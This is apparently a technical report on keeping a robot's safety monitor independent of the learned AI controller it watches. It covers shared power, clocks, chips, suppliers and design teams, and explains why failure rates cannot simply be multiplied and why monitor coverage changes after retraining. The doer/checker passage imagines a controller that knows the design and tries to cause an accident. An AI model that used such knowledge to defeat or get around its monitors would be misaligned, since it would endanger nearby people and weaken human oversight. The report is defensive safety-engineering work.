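# Separating a robot's safety monitor from the AI that controls it: power, clock, silicon, supplier and design team

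## What a safety monitor is and what it can share with the controller

A safety monitor is a system that watches a machine and can limit or stop its motion when a situation becomes dangerous. Simple ones are common in factories. A light curtain, for instance, projects a row of beams across the open side of a robot's work area, and the robot stops when someone breaks a beam.

This report covers safety monitors for robots with a *learned controller*, meaning a trained model and the computer it runs on, which together turn camera images and other readings into movement. Engineers did not write the rules the model follows and cannot test it on every scene it will meet. They therefore add another system, usually a simpler one, to monitor the controller, and base much of the case for safety on that monitor.

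The monitor helps only if it still works when the controller goes wrong. If both take their power from the same regulator, one electrical fault can disable both. A *coupling* is anything the controller and the monitor share, or through which one can affect the other. A *separation* is a design measure that removes or weakens one coupling. Designers use separations to seek *independence*, which means that a failure of the controller does not make the monitor more likely to fail.

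### One control cycle

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the control cycle of a current humanoid robot. Cameras in the head and palms, touch sensors in the fingertips, and joint position sensors feed a neural network named System 1, which produces a target for every joint 200 times a second. Another network, System 0, compares the targets with the actual state of the body and sends commands to the actuators 1,000 times a second. At each joint, a power-electronic device called a motor drive turns the command into current. The joint moves, its sensor measures the new position, and the cycle repeats. System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code, so even the robot's balance is learned.

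A monitor can take readings at several points in such a loop. It can have its own sensors pointed at the surroundings, as a light curtain does. It can read the joint sensors to check speed and posture, or read each command before it reaches the drives. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) adds that a monitor can also read the network's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Most of these choices couple the monitor to the controller. For example, a monitor that takes the robot's speed from the controller's joint sensors inherits every error in them.

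The monitor can also intervene at different points. A *safety filter* sits between the controller and the drives and changes an unsafe command as little as possible. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) gives an example for a robot arm controlled by a vision–language–action policy, a model that turns images and a spoken or written instruction into motion. The filter and the policy share a laptop processor. The policy runs on the processor's graphics unit and the filter's fast calculations run on its CPU, but the networks that identify and locate the hazard for the filter also run on the graphics unit.

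A monitor can also hand control to a simpler backup controller or stop the robot, instead of editing commands. Stopping requires a *stop path*, the chain of signals and switches through which the monitor brings the motors to a safe state. For a robot arm bolted to the floor, the path can end at a switch that cuts motor power, but a walking robot would fall over if its motors lost power. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, built a stop path for a Unitree G1 humanoid that moves small objects beside a conveyor. A light curtain detects a person, a safety-rated industrial computer outside the robot evaluates the signal, and a stop message goes out by radio. The robot's onboard Linux computer then instructs the learned balancing policy to come to a standstill. The parts up to the radio are certified, but Ding and colleagues claim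 no safety rating for the end of the chain, which runs on the robot's ordinary computer alongside the policy that has to carry out the stop.

According to *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), an emergency stop on a humanoid has to start a fallback controller that keeps the robot balanced, and from some states no safe stop is possible. The paper proposes a monitor that is itself a neural network, trained to predict how close the robot is to such a state. A monitor therefore does not have to be simple, though much of the argument for having one depends on it being easier to check than the controller.

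### Three arrangements

The *monitor-actuator pair* comes from embedded control and is typically used in electronic car throttles. One microcontroller, called the "actuator" although it only calculates, computes the command. The monitor runs on a second microcontroller, reads the same inputs and the resulting command, and checks whether the command is plausible given the inputs. If a check fails, the monitor resets the actuator processor through a hardware line or moves the mechanism to a safe position itself. The pattern assumes that the hardware is separate, so a crash on one processor cannot corrupt the other, and that the monitor can act without depending on the processor it monitors. The G1's stop path falls short of the pattern because it sends a stop request to software on the failing processor. The pattern does not cover sensor errors or design mistakes shared by both processors.

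Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, moved towards this arrangement in stages. Its *Built for the Real World* describes how the company first relied on a remote emergency stop and then added a safety controller outside the robot. When communication with that controller failed, the robot fell, so the safety equipment had created a new hazard. Agility then put a safety PLC (a programmable logic controller, a dedicated industrial computer) on board to step in if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. It also gave Digit a "category 1" stop, which keeps the motors powered while the robot slows down and only then cuts the power, as Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains. The company did not consider this enough to protect people nearby, and the Digits it has deployed work behind physical barriers.

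*Doer/checker* is a division of responsibility more than a hardware layout. The doer is complex, and nobody guarantees its behavior. The whole safety argument depends on the checker, which is simple and which developers build to a high standard. The checker must therefore be independent enough to work whatever the doer does. One test is to imagine a doer that knows the full design and tries to cause an accident. If it could succeed, the doer is safety-critical after all. Designs often fail this test because simple checkers are overcautious and designers let the doer overrule them. For example, a checker might keep a robot out of a narrow aisle that the robot could pass through.

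The other option is to make the checker smarter. A project at MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) relies on the fact that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one. A self-driving car's main controller works out the next step, and a small certifier checks it. The controller can supply evidence along with its proposed action. This keeps the certifier small, but it also couples the certifier to the controller, so the certifier can't assume the evidence is correct.

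A forklift design that NVIDIA published in 2026 shows how the boundary between controller and safety monitor can shift. Forklifts inside a trailer keep stopping because their onboard safety sensors register walls and cargo as obstacles. The design adds warehouse cameras that cover the loading area, and a decision program mutes the forklift's onboard safety system while no worker is there. That program runs on safety-rated processors, but it relies on an AI perception system to detect people. A further monitor turns the onboard protection back on if it detects blocked cameras or unfamiliar images. Muting improves throughput, but it also makes the perception system part of what keeps people safe, so designers using a doer/checker argument can no longer treat that system as a doer that can fail without endangering anyone.

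*Simplex* adds a backup controller. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, presented it as a way to try new control software in a running plant. Standard practice was to run copies of one program on several computers and follow the majority. They objected that replication "provides no defense against design or implementation errors", and that voting hinders upgrades, because a new version installed on a minority of the computers has no effect and a faulty one installed on the majority brings the system down. They proposed letting components behave differently as long as each meets the same safety requirements. In the form that Nesti and colleagues use, a high-performance controller drives the robot, and a safety monitor switches between it and a safe backup controller.

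The monitor may leave the high-performance controller in charge only while the safe controller could still recover the robot. The states from which recovery is certain make up the safe controller's *region of attraction*. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) studies a wheeled robot that follows a path. Its state x consists of two numbers, the sideways distance from the path and the error in heading. A standard method looks for a function V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a matrix of weights, that keeps decreasing while the safe controller drives. If V decreases everywhere inside the ellipse xᵀPx ≤ c, a robot that starts inside stays there and returns to the path. The monitor then only has to compute V, compare it with c, and switch early enough that the robot is still inside the ellipse when the safe controller takes over.

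Checking the ellipse takes little computation, but it is often much smaller than the true region, so the monitor takes control away too soon. Jäger and colleagues enlarged it by calculating regions for different conditions in advance and combining them as the robot drives. Their decision step took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period, and the robot stayed safe with a controller trained by imitation. They chose Simplex over safety filters partly because a filter can switch on and off rapidly near the boundary, which makes the motion jerky and wears out the motors. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) also recommend a Simplex layer, for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models, in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*.

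A proof of this kind covers the physics of the robot and the behaviour of the safe controller, but assumes that the monitor runs on time, on a working processor, with a correct reading of x. Sha and colleagues explicitly stated one such assumption, that the operating system must never make an urgent task wait indefinitely for a less urgent one. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009), in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, pointed out that fault tolerance inside the application, even with a formal proof, leaves the system exposed to errors in the operating system, the middleware and the microprocessor. They designed hardware and software together to protect against faults in those layers too, and their inverted pendulum, a standard balancing test, withstood injected faults in the controller and operating system.

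Nesti and colleagues partly separate the monitor from the neural network. They run the neural network under Linux, and the monitor and safe controller under a real-time operating system, on a single chip. A hypervisor, a thin layer of software beneath both operating systems, keeps the two sides apart. They rejected separate computers because many robots have little room for the extra size, weight and power. In this design, the monitor can keep running if Linux crashes, but both sides fail if the chip does.

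TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* describes a related design for self-driving cars, which it attributes to Hermann Kopetz. The driving system, the monitor and the fallback are separate "fault-containment units", each of which may fail in any way, and a decision system chooses between outputs. TTTech Auto, which sells this kind of safety analysis, reports that an exhaustive computer search of the failure scenarios found the architecture safe. But the search uses an abstract model, and if the real units share a power supply or a mistaken specification, a single fault can affect units that are separate in the model.

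### Kinds of fault and kinds of failure

Safety engineers sort faults by origin. A *random hardware fault* is physical and arises at an unpredictable time, as when the position sensor in a robot's elbow wears out and starts to report the wrong angle. A *systematic fault* is a mistake in specification, design, code, training or manufacture, and every copy of the product has it. For example, if the training images for a robot's person detector included nobody kneeling, every robot of that model may miss a kneeling technician.

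In *Failures and Failure Classification*, teaching slides on the general functional-safety standard IEC 61508, Lundteigen and Rausand stress that a systematic fault can lie hidden for a long time. It causes a failure only under a triggering condition, and the failure recurs whenever that condition returns, until someone corrects the design or the process behind it. Lundteigen and Rausand also count mistakes in installation and use as systematic faults, such as a sensor in the wrong place or a detector left in bypass mode. A monitor can therefore pass every test in the factory and still have a systematic fault at the customer's site.

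Failures differ in how they spread as well as in how they originate. Robot makers borrow much of the vocabulary from the car industry's standard ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), which defines a *common-cause failure* as the failure of two or more elements resulting directly from one event or root cause. On a robot, several motors that start at once can pull down the battery voltage and reset both the controller and the monitor. Motors cause voltage swings even on small robots. The two-armed robot in *Cutting the Cord* (Shaw, Liu and colleagues, 2026), costing under $1,300, has three separate power buses to shield its computer from them. In a *cascading failure*, the failure of one element makes another fail. For example, a controller whose software is stuck in an endless loop might flood the robot's internal network with messages, so that the monitor's stop signal arrives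 too late.

Either kind of fault can produce either kind of failure. A worn-out voltage regulator is a random fault, but it becomes a common cause if both systems depend on it. Copying can turn a systematic fault into a common cause because, as Lundteigen and Rausand note, the copies fail together under similar conditions. Comparing two copies does not always reveal the fault. ISO gives the example of a system with two temperature sensors that reacts when their readings differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors drift in the same direction, the difference stays small and the system does not react.

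### Three meanings of independence

People who call a monitor "independent" may mean that it is physically separate from the controller, that the controller cannot disturb it, or that its failures are statistically unrelated to the controller's. A monitor can have one of these properties without the others.

*Physical separation* means using different boxes, boards or chips. It is the easiest property to inspect, and it limits the spread of heat, short circuits and software crashes. It does not guarantee any of the other properties, since two boxes on one network cable can still interfere with each other.

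*Freedom from interference* covers only cascading failures that lead to the violation of a safety goal, according to *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms*, an explanation by the certification company exida. It does not cover common-cause failures. The hypervisor in the design by Nesti and colleagues is there to provide freedom from interference by limiting what the Linux side can do to the monitor, though both are on one chip.

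The definition also misses some kinds of interference. Haworth (2017), in *A question about ISO26262*, a message to a system safety mailing list, observed that it requires the first element to fail, although an element can cause another to fail while working correctly itself. A learned controller might meet every deadline and move the robot well while using so much of the shared memory that the monitor runs late. The 2018 definition of cascading failure still begins with a failure of the first element, but anyone examining a robot would do well to count the overloaded memory as interference.

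Failures of the controller and monitor are statistically independent if P(C and M) = P(C) × P(M), where C is a dangerous failure of the controller and M is a failure of the monitor over the same period. Equivalently, P(M | C) = P(M), so knowing that the controller has failed does not change the probability that the monitor has failed. This is the property that protects people, because the monitor matters most when the controller has already failed, but it is also the hardest to show. What ISO 26262 calls "independence" is meant to achieve it through engineering, by ruling out both cascading and common-cause failures that would violate a safety goal.

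A warehouse robot's monitor might have its own housing, battery, processor, camera and switch for the motor power, with no cable connecting it to the controller. To save effort, the developers gave both the same person detector, trained on the same images. A worker walks past carrying a large sheet of reflective insulation. The controller's detector misses the worker, so the robot drives on, and the monitor's detector, given almost the same scene, misses the worker too. Neither system interfered with the other, but their failures are strongly linked because a scene that defeats one detector tends to defeat its copy.

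### The dimensions of separation

That monitor shared nothing electrical with the controller, but it failed because of something a wiring diagram does not show. Separation therefore has to cover more than hardware. The table lists the ways designers can separate a controller and a monitor.

| Dimension | What each system has for itself | Shared fault that separation should remove |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Supply and voltage regulator | A voltage dip or dead regulator disables both |
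| Clock | Oscillator, reset and timers | A stopped or drifting clock freezes or mistimes both |
| Silicon | Chip, memory and internal connections | A chip defect or blocked memory stops both |
| Sensors and stop path | Measurements, and a route to the motors | A false reading misleads both; a hung controller blocks the stop |
| Supplier | Parts and software from different companies | One vendor's design flaw or bad batch is in both |
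| Design team | People who specify, write and test it | One misunderstanding ends up in both |

Separate power and clocks mainly protect against physical faults, while different suppliers and design teams protect against systematic ones. Silicon matters for both kinds of fault, because a chip can wear out and can also contain a design error. Most of these choices allow partial separation. For example, Texas Instruments (2022) lists designs for a robot controller with two safety channels that put both channels on external chips, one inside a main processor and one outside, or both inside.

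One product can also score very differently from row to row. NVIDIA's IGX Thor robot computer has a safety island, a set of processors reserved for safety functions. The island has its own power rail and clocks but is on the same chip as the processors that run the AI. A separate safety microcontroller sits on the circuit board. NVIDIA supplies the AI processors, the safety island, the hypervisor and reference firmware for the microcontroller. A robot maker who uses the whole package gets separate power and clocks for the safety island and a second chip for some of the monitoring, but still depends on one company for most of both the monitor and the controller.

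## Why the two failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

Robot makers cannot prove that a learned controller is safe, but they can try to calculate how often a robot with a safety monitor will hurt someone. The usual calculation runs as follows:

1. The controller issues hazardous commands at a rate r. A hazardous command is one that would injure someone if nothing intervened.
2. The monitor fails to avert a fraction m of hazardous situations. Its *coverage*, the share it does avert, is 1 − m.
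3. An accident requires both failures, so accidents occur at the rate r × m.

The two failure rates can be multiplied only if the controller and the monitor fail independently. In that case, if the controller errs once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one hazard in 1,000, the robot would be expected to injure someone about once in a million hours.

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) call multiplying r by m an "illusory" solution, because m depends on the controller. The method is attractive because measuring r and m separately takes far less testing than measuring the accident rate, which would need millions of hours of operation. If m did not depend on the controller, the maker could also retrain the controller as often as it liked, measure r again and keep the old value of m.

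Step 3 is correct only if m is the monitor's miss rate *given that this controller has made an error*. In the notation of the previous section, the accident rate is r × P(M | C). Developers often use a different number, such as the fraction of a standard test set that the monitor misses, or the fraction of time its hardware is out of order. Even if accurate, either figure may be the wrong one to multiply by r.

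Sorting the hazards into types makes the dependence visible. Let qᵢ be the share of the controller's hazardous commands that are of type i, and mᵢ the fraction of that type that the monitor misses. Then

m = q₁m₁ + q₂m₂ + …

The monitor's overall miss rate, m, depends on its miss rate for each type of hazard (mᵢ) and on the share of the controller's hazardous commands that are of that type (qᵢ). Suppose a robot arm's monitor misses 1% of fast swings towards a person and 40% of slow squeezes against a workbench. If 90% of the controller's hazardous commands are swings and the rest are squeezes, m is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.40, or about 5%. If retraining the controller removes most of the swings, so that half the remaining hazardous commands are squeezes, m rises to about 20% even though the monitor is unchanged.

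### A worked example

Shared causes can make the calculation wrong even when the controller never changes. In an example with invented figures, a warehouse robot's controller issues a hazardous command once per 1,000 hours, so r = 10⁻³ per hour. The monitor averts every hazard while its hardware works. Faults that silently disable this hardware arise at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and technicians find them only in a yearly test, every 8,760 hours. A fault can arise at any time between tests, so it stays hidden for half a year on average. The monitor is therefore out of action for 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ of the time. Multiplying by r gives 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour. A fleet of 1,000 such robots working around the clock would have about four accidents a year.

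Now suppose that 1% of the hazardous commands have a cause that also disables the monitor, such as a voltage dip that corrupts the controller's calculation and resets the monitor's processor. These commands occur at a rate of 0.01 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵ per hour, and each one causes an accident. This rate is about 23 times the accident rate from independent failures, and it brings the fleet's total to about 90 accidents a year.

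Better monitor hardware would hardly help. Monthly tests would cut the independent part to a twelfth but leave the shared part unchanged. Multiplying the two failure rates gives a fair estimate only if shared causes account for far fewer than one in 2,300 hazardous commands. At one in 2,300, the two parts are equal.

To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 2,300 hazardous commands has a shared cause, investigators would have to examine almost 7,000 of them and find no shared cause in any. At one hazardous command per 1,000 hours, that would take almost 7 million hours of operation, and multiplying the failure rates was supposed to make such a test unnecessary. In practice, designers have to argue from the design that shared causes are rare, which is why the individual separations matter.

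### The beta factor

Reliability engineers account for shared causes with a standard parameter, the *beta factor* (β), which they use mostly for redundant parts of the same kind. For example, a robot may have two identical relays, either of which can cut the power to its motors. If each relay develops dangerous hidden faults at the rate λ, β is the fraction of λ that comes from causes that disable both. Each relay fails on its own at the rate (1 − β)λ, and both fail together at the rate βλ.

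With λ = 10⁻⁷ per hour and a test every T = 8,760 hours, two fully independent relays would both be out of action for a fraction (λT)²/3 ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ of the time. A β of 2% adds βλT/2 ≈ 8.8 × 10⁻⁶, about 34 times as much. The benefit of the second relay therefore depends almost entirely on β, which engineers usually estimate by awarding points for protective measures.

For a learned controller, the failures that β leaves out matter more than those it includes. In functional-safety practice, β covers hardware failures, not systematic faults such as a mistaken specification or flawed training images that both systems share. It also excludes cases where a healthy monitor misses a hazard because the scene is difficult. The model assumes that one cause strikes both parts, so it leaves out cascading failures. Finally, the definition needs a single failure rate λ for both parts, but a graphics processor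 running a neural network and a small safety microcontroller have different rates.

The 1% in the warehouse example is a share of all hazardous commands, whatever their cause, so it is not a β. Suppose that 99 in 100 hazardous commands come from the model misjudging a scene while every component works. The rest come from hardware faults, at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and a designer applies a β of 2% to them. The resulting allowance is 0.02 × 10⁻⁵ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, a fiftieth of the true shared part. If the controller and monitor use the same person detector, the calculation omits that coupling.

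### Common causes in four driving architectures

A group at the University of Florence, with two co-authors from TTTech Auto, included common causes in a comparison of whole architectures. Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, modeled four designs for a car that drives itself on the highway:

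- *Triple modular redundancy*: three complete driving channels with different software, and voters that follow the majority.
- *Channel-wise doer/checker/fallback*: the Kopetz design, in which one monitor checks both the main driving system and the fallback.
- *Layer-wise doer/checker/fallback*: a main layer and a fallback layer, each with its own controller and checker.
- *AD-EYE*: a main channel, a supervisor that sets limits on when the main channel may drive, and a fallback that nobody checks.

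In the model, every complex component, including the monitors, has a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and every simple component, such as a voter, has a rate of 10⁻⁶. In the baseline, 87.5% of a complex component's failures are independent. The other 12.5%, which is much like a beta factor, come from common causes that affect two or more components at once. A failed component produces wrong outputs 30% of the time and otherwise goes silent. If no channel can drive, the car attempts a pre-programmed emergency stop, which succeeds 85% of the time.

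The layer-wise design was the safest over the 35,000 operating hours that the group plotted, followed by the channel-wise design. In the long run, AD-EYE was the most likely to end in a safe stop. The layer-wise design was among the least likely because it keeps driving after partial failures, so more failures can accumulate.

Drago and colleagues then varied the balance between independent and common causes. The common-cause share ranged from 5% to 20% in their list of settings, or to 15% in their discussion, so they had no case without common causes. The ranking by mean time to failure and the long-run split between safe and unsafe endings stayed the same. Surprisingly, the mean time to failure fell as the independent share rose.

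This happens because the model fixes each component's failure rate λ, so fewer separate events occur when more failures share a cause. For three complex components, if a share p of failures is independent, events arrive at a rate of roughly 3λp + λ(1 − p). The rate is 2.75 × 10⁻⁵ per hour at p = 0.875 and 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ at p = 0.95. The model also counts a safe stop at the roadside as a failure, so a longer time to failure does not mean fewer accidents.

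The study cannot show how much common causes add, because it includes no case without them, so its results are not evidence that common causes hardly matter. It also assumes constant failure rates, whatever the car is looking at. In the model, the monitor is therefore no more likely to give a wrong verdict in a scene that has just confused the driving system, unless a common-cause event strikes both. This leaves out the coupling that learned perception makes most likely. The group describes its parameter values as preliminary estimates and has not checked the results against real systems. The comparison is useful for choosing between ways of handling a failure, but it does not provide a value for m.

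### Retraining the controller changes the monitor's coverage

Terrosi and colleagues used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to test whether m stays the same when the controller improves. A neural network drove the car from camera images, and they saved it at five stages of its training. The monitor contained no machine learning and never changed. It compared successive lidar scans (laser measurements of distance) to locate objects ahead and estimate their relative speed, and it braked when the car came too close to stop in time. The controller and monitor therefore used different sensors and methods, as good practice recommends.

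The test set had 2,400 scenarios: 150 starting points, each with its own route, under four traffic conditions with four random variations of each. Every controller drove all of them without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The simulator then replayed each recorded trip with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Without this limit, an early false alarm could have slowed the car and prevented the crash under study. So the monitor could prevent crashes in this experiment, but it could not cause them.

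The first three columns of figures are for the easiest traffic condition, with 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles on the map. The last column is an average over all four conditions.

| Training stage | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor | With monitor, all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 | 0.256 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 | 0.217 |
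| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 | 0.206 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 | 0.174 |

Between the second and fifth stages, the controller became much safer on its own, but the car with the monitor became more dangerous, going from an average of 0.154 crashes per kilometer to 0.174. The contrast was greatest with twice the usual number of vehicles, where the fifth-stage controller caused 26% fewer crashes than the second-stage controller when both drove without the monitor, but 18% more when both drove with it. Using the monitor's stage-two coverage to predict the stage-five crash rate would have given 0.107 crashes per kilometer, 39% below the true figure.

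In the easiest condition, training removed more than half of the crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, but did not reduce the rate of crashes that the monitor missed. The second controller produced 0.38 crashes per kilometer that the monitor prevented and 0.12 that it missed. For the fifth controller, the figures were about 0.165 and 0.125.

The researchers' car was immature and crashed far more often than any real product, which let them count many events but makes the numbers useless as predictions. They say the result proves that the effect exists, but not whether such surprises are common or rare in real vehicles. The five stages also came from a single training process, and the final car was still safer with its monitor than the first one had been. The experiment does rule out a safety argument that assumes constant coverage.

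*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) found the same drop in coverage but a better overall result. A simulated robot arm tried to place a cube in a tray, and a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, judged from a final picture whether the arm had succeeded. After every 100 attempts, the researchers refitted the few adjustable settings in the arm's control program to the attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes. The training did not use the model's verdicts, so the arm could not have learned to fool the model.

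Success rose from 66.8% without training to 97.0% with it. "Hovers", failures in which the gripper was still holding the cube above the tray floor, fell from 15.9% of attempts to 1.8%, but the share of them that the judge accepted as successes rose from 31.1% to 50.0%. This was largely because training left a larger proportion of hovers in which the cube hung just above the floor, where the tray's rim can hide the gap from a low camera. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it.

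Accepted hovers still fell overall, from 5.0% to 0.9% of attempts. Improving the controller makes the whole system worse only if the miss rate rises by a larger factor than the hazard rate falls. In both experiments the miss rate rose by a factor of about 1.6. The driving controller's crash rate had fallen by a factor of only 1.4, while the hover rate had fallen by a factor of nine. Even in the hover experiment, reusing the old miss rate would have predicted about 55 accepted hovers in the 10,000 attempts made during training, but the judge accepted 86.

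Guan and colleagues studied a judge that decides whether an attempt succeeded, which is a simpler job than stopping a robot in time. They showed the effect for one task, one judge and one camera position. Some of the effect came from the fitting procedure, but the judge's miss rate still rose to 41.4% when they refitted the settings to all attempts, good and bad. A neural controller might behave differently.

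Each new version of the controller therefore needs a new measurement of m, on the hazards that this version produces. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), on robots that take part in their own improvement, likewise recommends checking detection errors, response delays and the feasibility of recovery together after any change to the controller, monitor or backup controller. These checks become harder as controllers improve, because there are fewer failures to measure. The trained arm produced only 175 hovers, compared with 1,592 for the untrained one. Developers can stage extra hazards near the boundary between success and failure, as in the test with the tray rim, but they have to know where that boundary is.

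### A monitor that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, derived one product that retraining does not invalidate. They derived it for systems like the one that protects the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Sizewell has a primary protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler, hard-wired secondary one, and either can shut down the reactor. The primary system was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands, which are occasions when the reactor must shut down. Even if the secondary system did equally well, nobody could claim one joint failure in a million demands, because demands that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other.

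Littlewood and Rushby replaced the question of how often the simple system fails with the question of whether it is *perfect*, meaning that it will never fail however long it operates. Call the complex system A and the simple one B. The argument then has three steps:

1. An accident requires A and B to fail on the same demand.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. So P(A fails and B fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
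3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, the same on every demand. Knowing it does not change the probability that A fails on this one. So P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

Step 3 can multiply its two factors because only one of them concerns the present demand. B's perfection covers every demand, so a difficult demand can no longer raise both factors at once. This requires a pessimistic assumption in step 2, which treats an imperfect B as if it failed every time A did.

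When a monitor watches a controller in continuous operation, the same reasoning shows that the accident rate is at most the controller's failure rate, r, times the probability that the monitor is imperfect. In the warehouse example, r is 10⁻³ per hour. If assessors put the probability that the monitor's design is imperfect at 10⁻³, there are at most 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour. After the controller is retrained, assessors need to re-estimate only r. The probability of imperfection stays the same because a monitor that handles every hazard also handles whatever new mixture of hazards the controller produces.

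This 10⁻⁶ differs from an ordinary accident rate because every copy of the monitor has the same design, so either all the monitors in a fleet are perfect or none are. The calculation allows a 999 in 1,000 chance that the design never fails, and a one in 1,000 chance that it may fail as often as once per 1,000 hours on every robot. The average is acceptable, but an owner of 1,000 robots will get one outcome or the other across the whole fleet.

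Assessors also have to justify the probability of imperfection. Littlewood and Rushby think 10⁻³ is plausible for a very simple program with a computer-checked proof of correctness and thorough testing. They attribute most of that probability to errors in formally stating what the program should do and to gaps between the proof and the code that runs, and about 10⁻⁴ to incorrect results from the proof-checking software. A single failure in the final tests invalidates the claim, because the monitor is then known to be imperfect.

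Even so, the assessors' doubts about A and B may be linked. If the engineers misunderstood what the whole system must do, both parts are probably wrong. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into a separate term C, the probability of a fault common to both, and assume the worst if there is one. The limit on the probability of failure per demand becomes

C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

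They suggest C = 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ for each of the others, which gives a total of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, nine-tenths of it from C. Improving both systems tenfold would reduce the product to 10⁻⁸ but leave the total at almost exactly 10⁻⁵. The proof removes one obstacle to multiplication, but shared causes still dominate the result, as in the warehouse example. If the controller and monitor run on the same operating system or hypervisor, doubts about that software also belong in C.

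### Hardware faults, poor sensor data and wrong specifications

In this argument, perfection is a property of the design, so a perfectly designed monitor can still fail if its processor breaks. Littlewood and Rushby leave out hardware failures to keep the model simple, and note that others could add them. For the warehouse robot, the monitor's hidden hardware faults add 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour to the limit of 10⁻⁶, if they are independent of the controller's errors. If 1% of hazardous commands share a cause with a monitor failure, that adds another 10⁻⁵, for a total of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Separate power supplies, clocks and chips reduce this last and largest part, which the proof of the monitor's software does not affect.

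For monitored systems, Littlewood and Rushby add a term for failures in mechanisms that the controller and monitor share, such as sensors. Giving the monitor its own sensors reduces this term but does not make the monitor perfect. A lidar may receive no usable reflection from a glass door, and even flawless software cannot brake for an obstacle missing from its data. If perfection requires detecting every obstacle, few monitors of a robot's surroundings can be called perfect.

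The lidar monitor in the driving experiment is certainly imperfect, because it missed at least 24% of crashes at every stage of training. Its probability of imperfection is therefore 1, which makes the bound on the accident rate equal to the controller's own crash rate. This means the bound is no help in the case where coverage was seen to fall. The same goes for any monitor that is itself a neural network, such as the one that predicts whether a humanoid can still stop safely. Monitors with a narrow task and direct measurements are better candidates for perfection, for instance one that cuts motor power when a joint turns faster than a fixed limit. Such a monitor might be perfect at enforcing the limit, but it will not stop an arm that moves slowly into someone's hand.

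A monitor that does exactly what its designers specified can still fail if the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in May 1997. A monitor on board treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as impossible, and so as a sign of a faulty data connection. When the aircraft really did roll that fast, the monitor reset the connection, and the pilots' displays went blank for a time while they were trying to recover. The monitor's software worked correctly, but its designers had chosen a poor indicator of the fault they wanted to detect.

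This was also a false alarm, a kind of failure that r × m does not include. Littlewood and Rushby calculate its risk separately and find that if a monitor's unnecessary interventions are dangerous, its probability of imperfection with respect to them may need to be as low as 10⁻⁶. A fixed robot arm that stops for no reason loses some production time. The stricter figure is more appropriate for a walking robot that may fall on someone when it stops.

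A specification that was right when engineers wrote it can also become wrong later. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, simulated a wheeled robot that steers between ten round obstacles under a learned controller. A safety filter lets a command through only if it keeps the robot farther from each obstacle than the robot's braking distance, mv²/(2F), where m here is the robot's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its maximum braking force. At 2 meters per second, a 50 kg robot that can brake with 100 newtons needs 1 meter to stop. With a 25 kg load it needs 1.5 meters, and a filter that still assumes 50 kg will approve commands that end in a collision.

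In the simulations, filters with outdated values for mass or braking force let collisions through, and correcting the values prevented those collisions. Stolz and colleagues propose linking the filter to the robot's engineering models, so that a recorded change in mass or brakes updates the filter automatically. This works only for changes that someone records. If a warehouse worker puts an extra crate on the robot, or the brakes wear faster than expected, the filter keeps calculating without error from the old values.

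## Separate power

Most mobile robots have one battery, which powers the learned controller, the safety monitor and the motors. The battery feeds a main supply line called the *bus*, often at 24 or 48 volts, which powers the motor drives directly. The electronics need lower voltages, so a converter steps the bus down to 12 or 5 volts, and regulators near each chip lower the voltage again and hold it steady. A large processor needs several voltages, each carried by a separate line called a *rail*. All the current returns to the battery through a common conductor, the *ground*.

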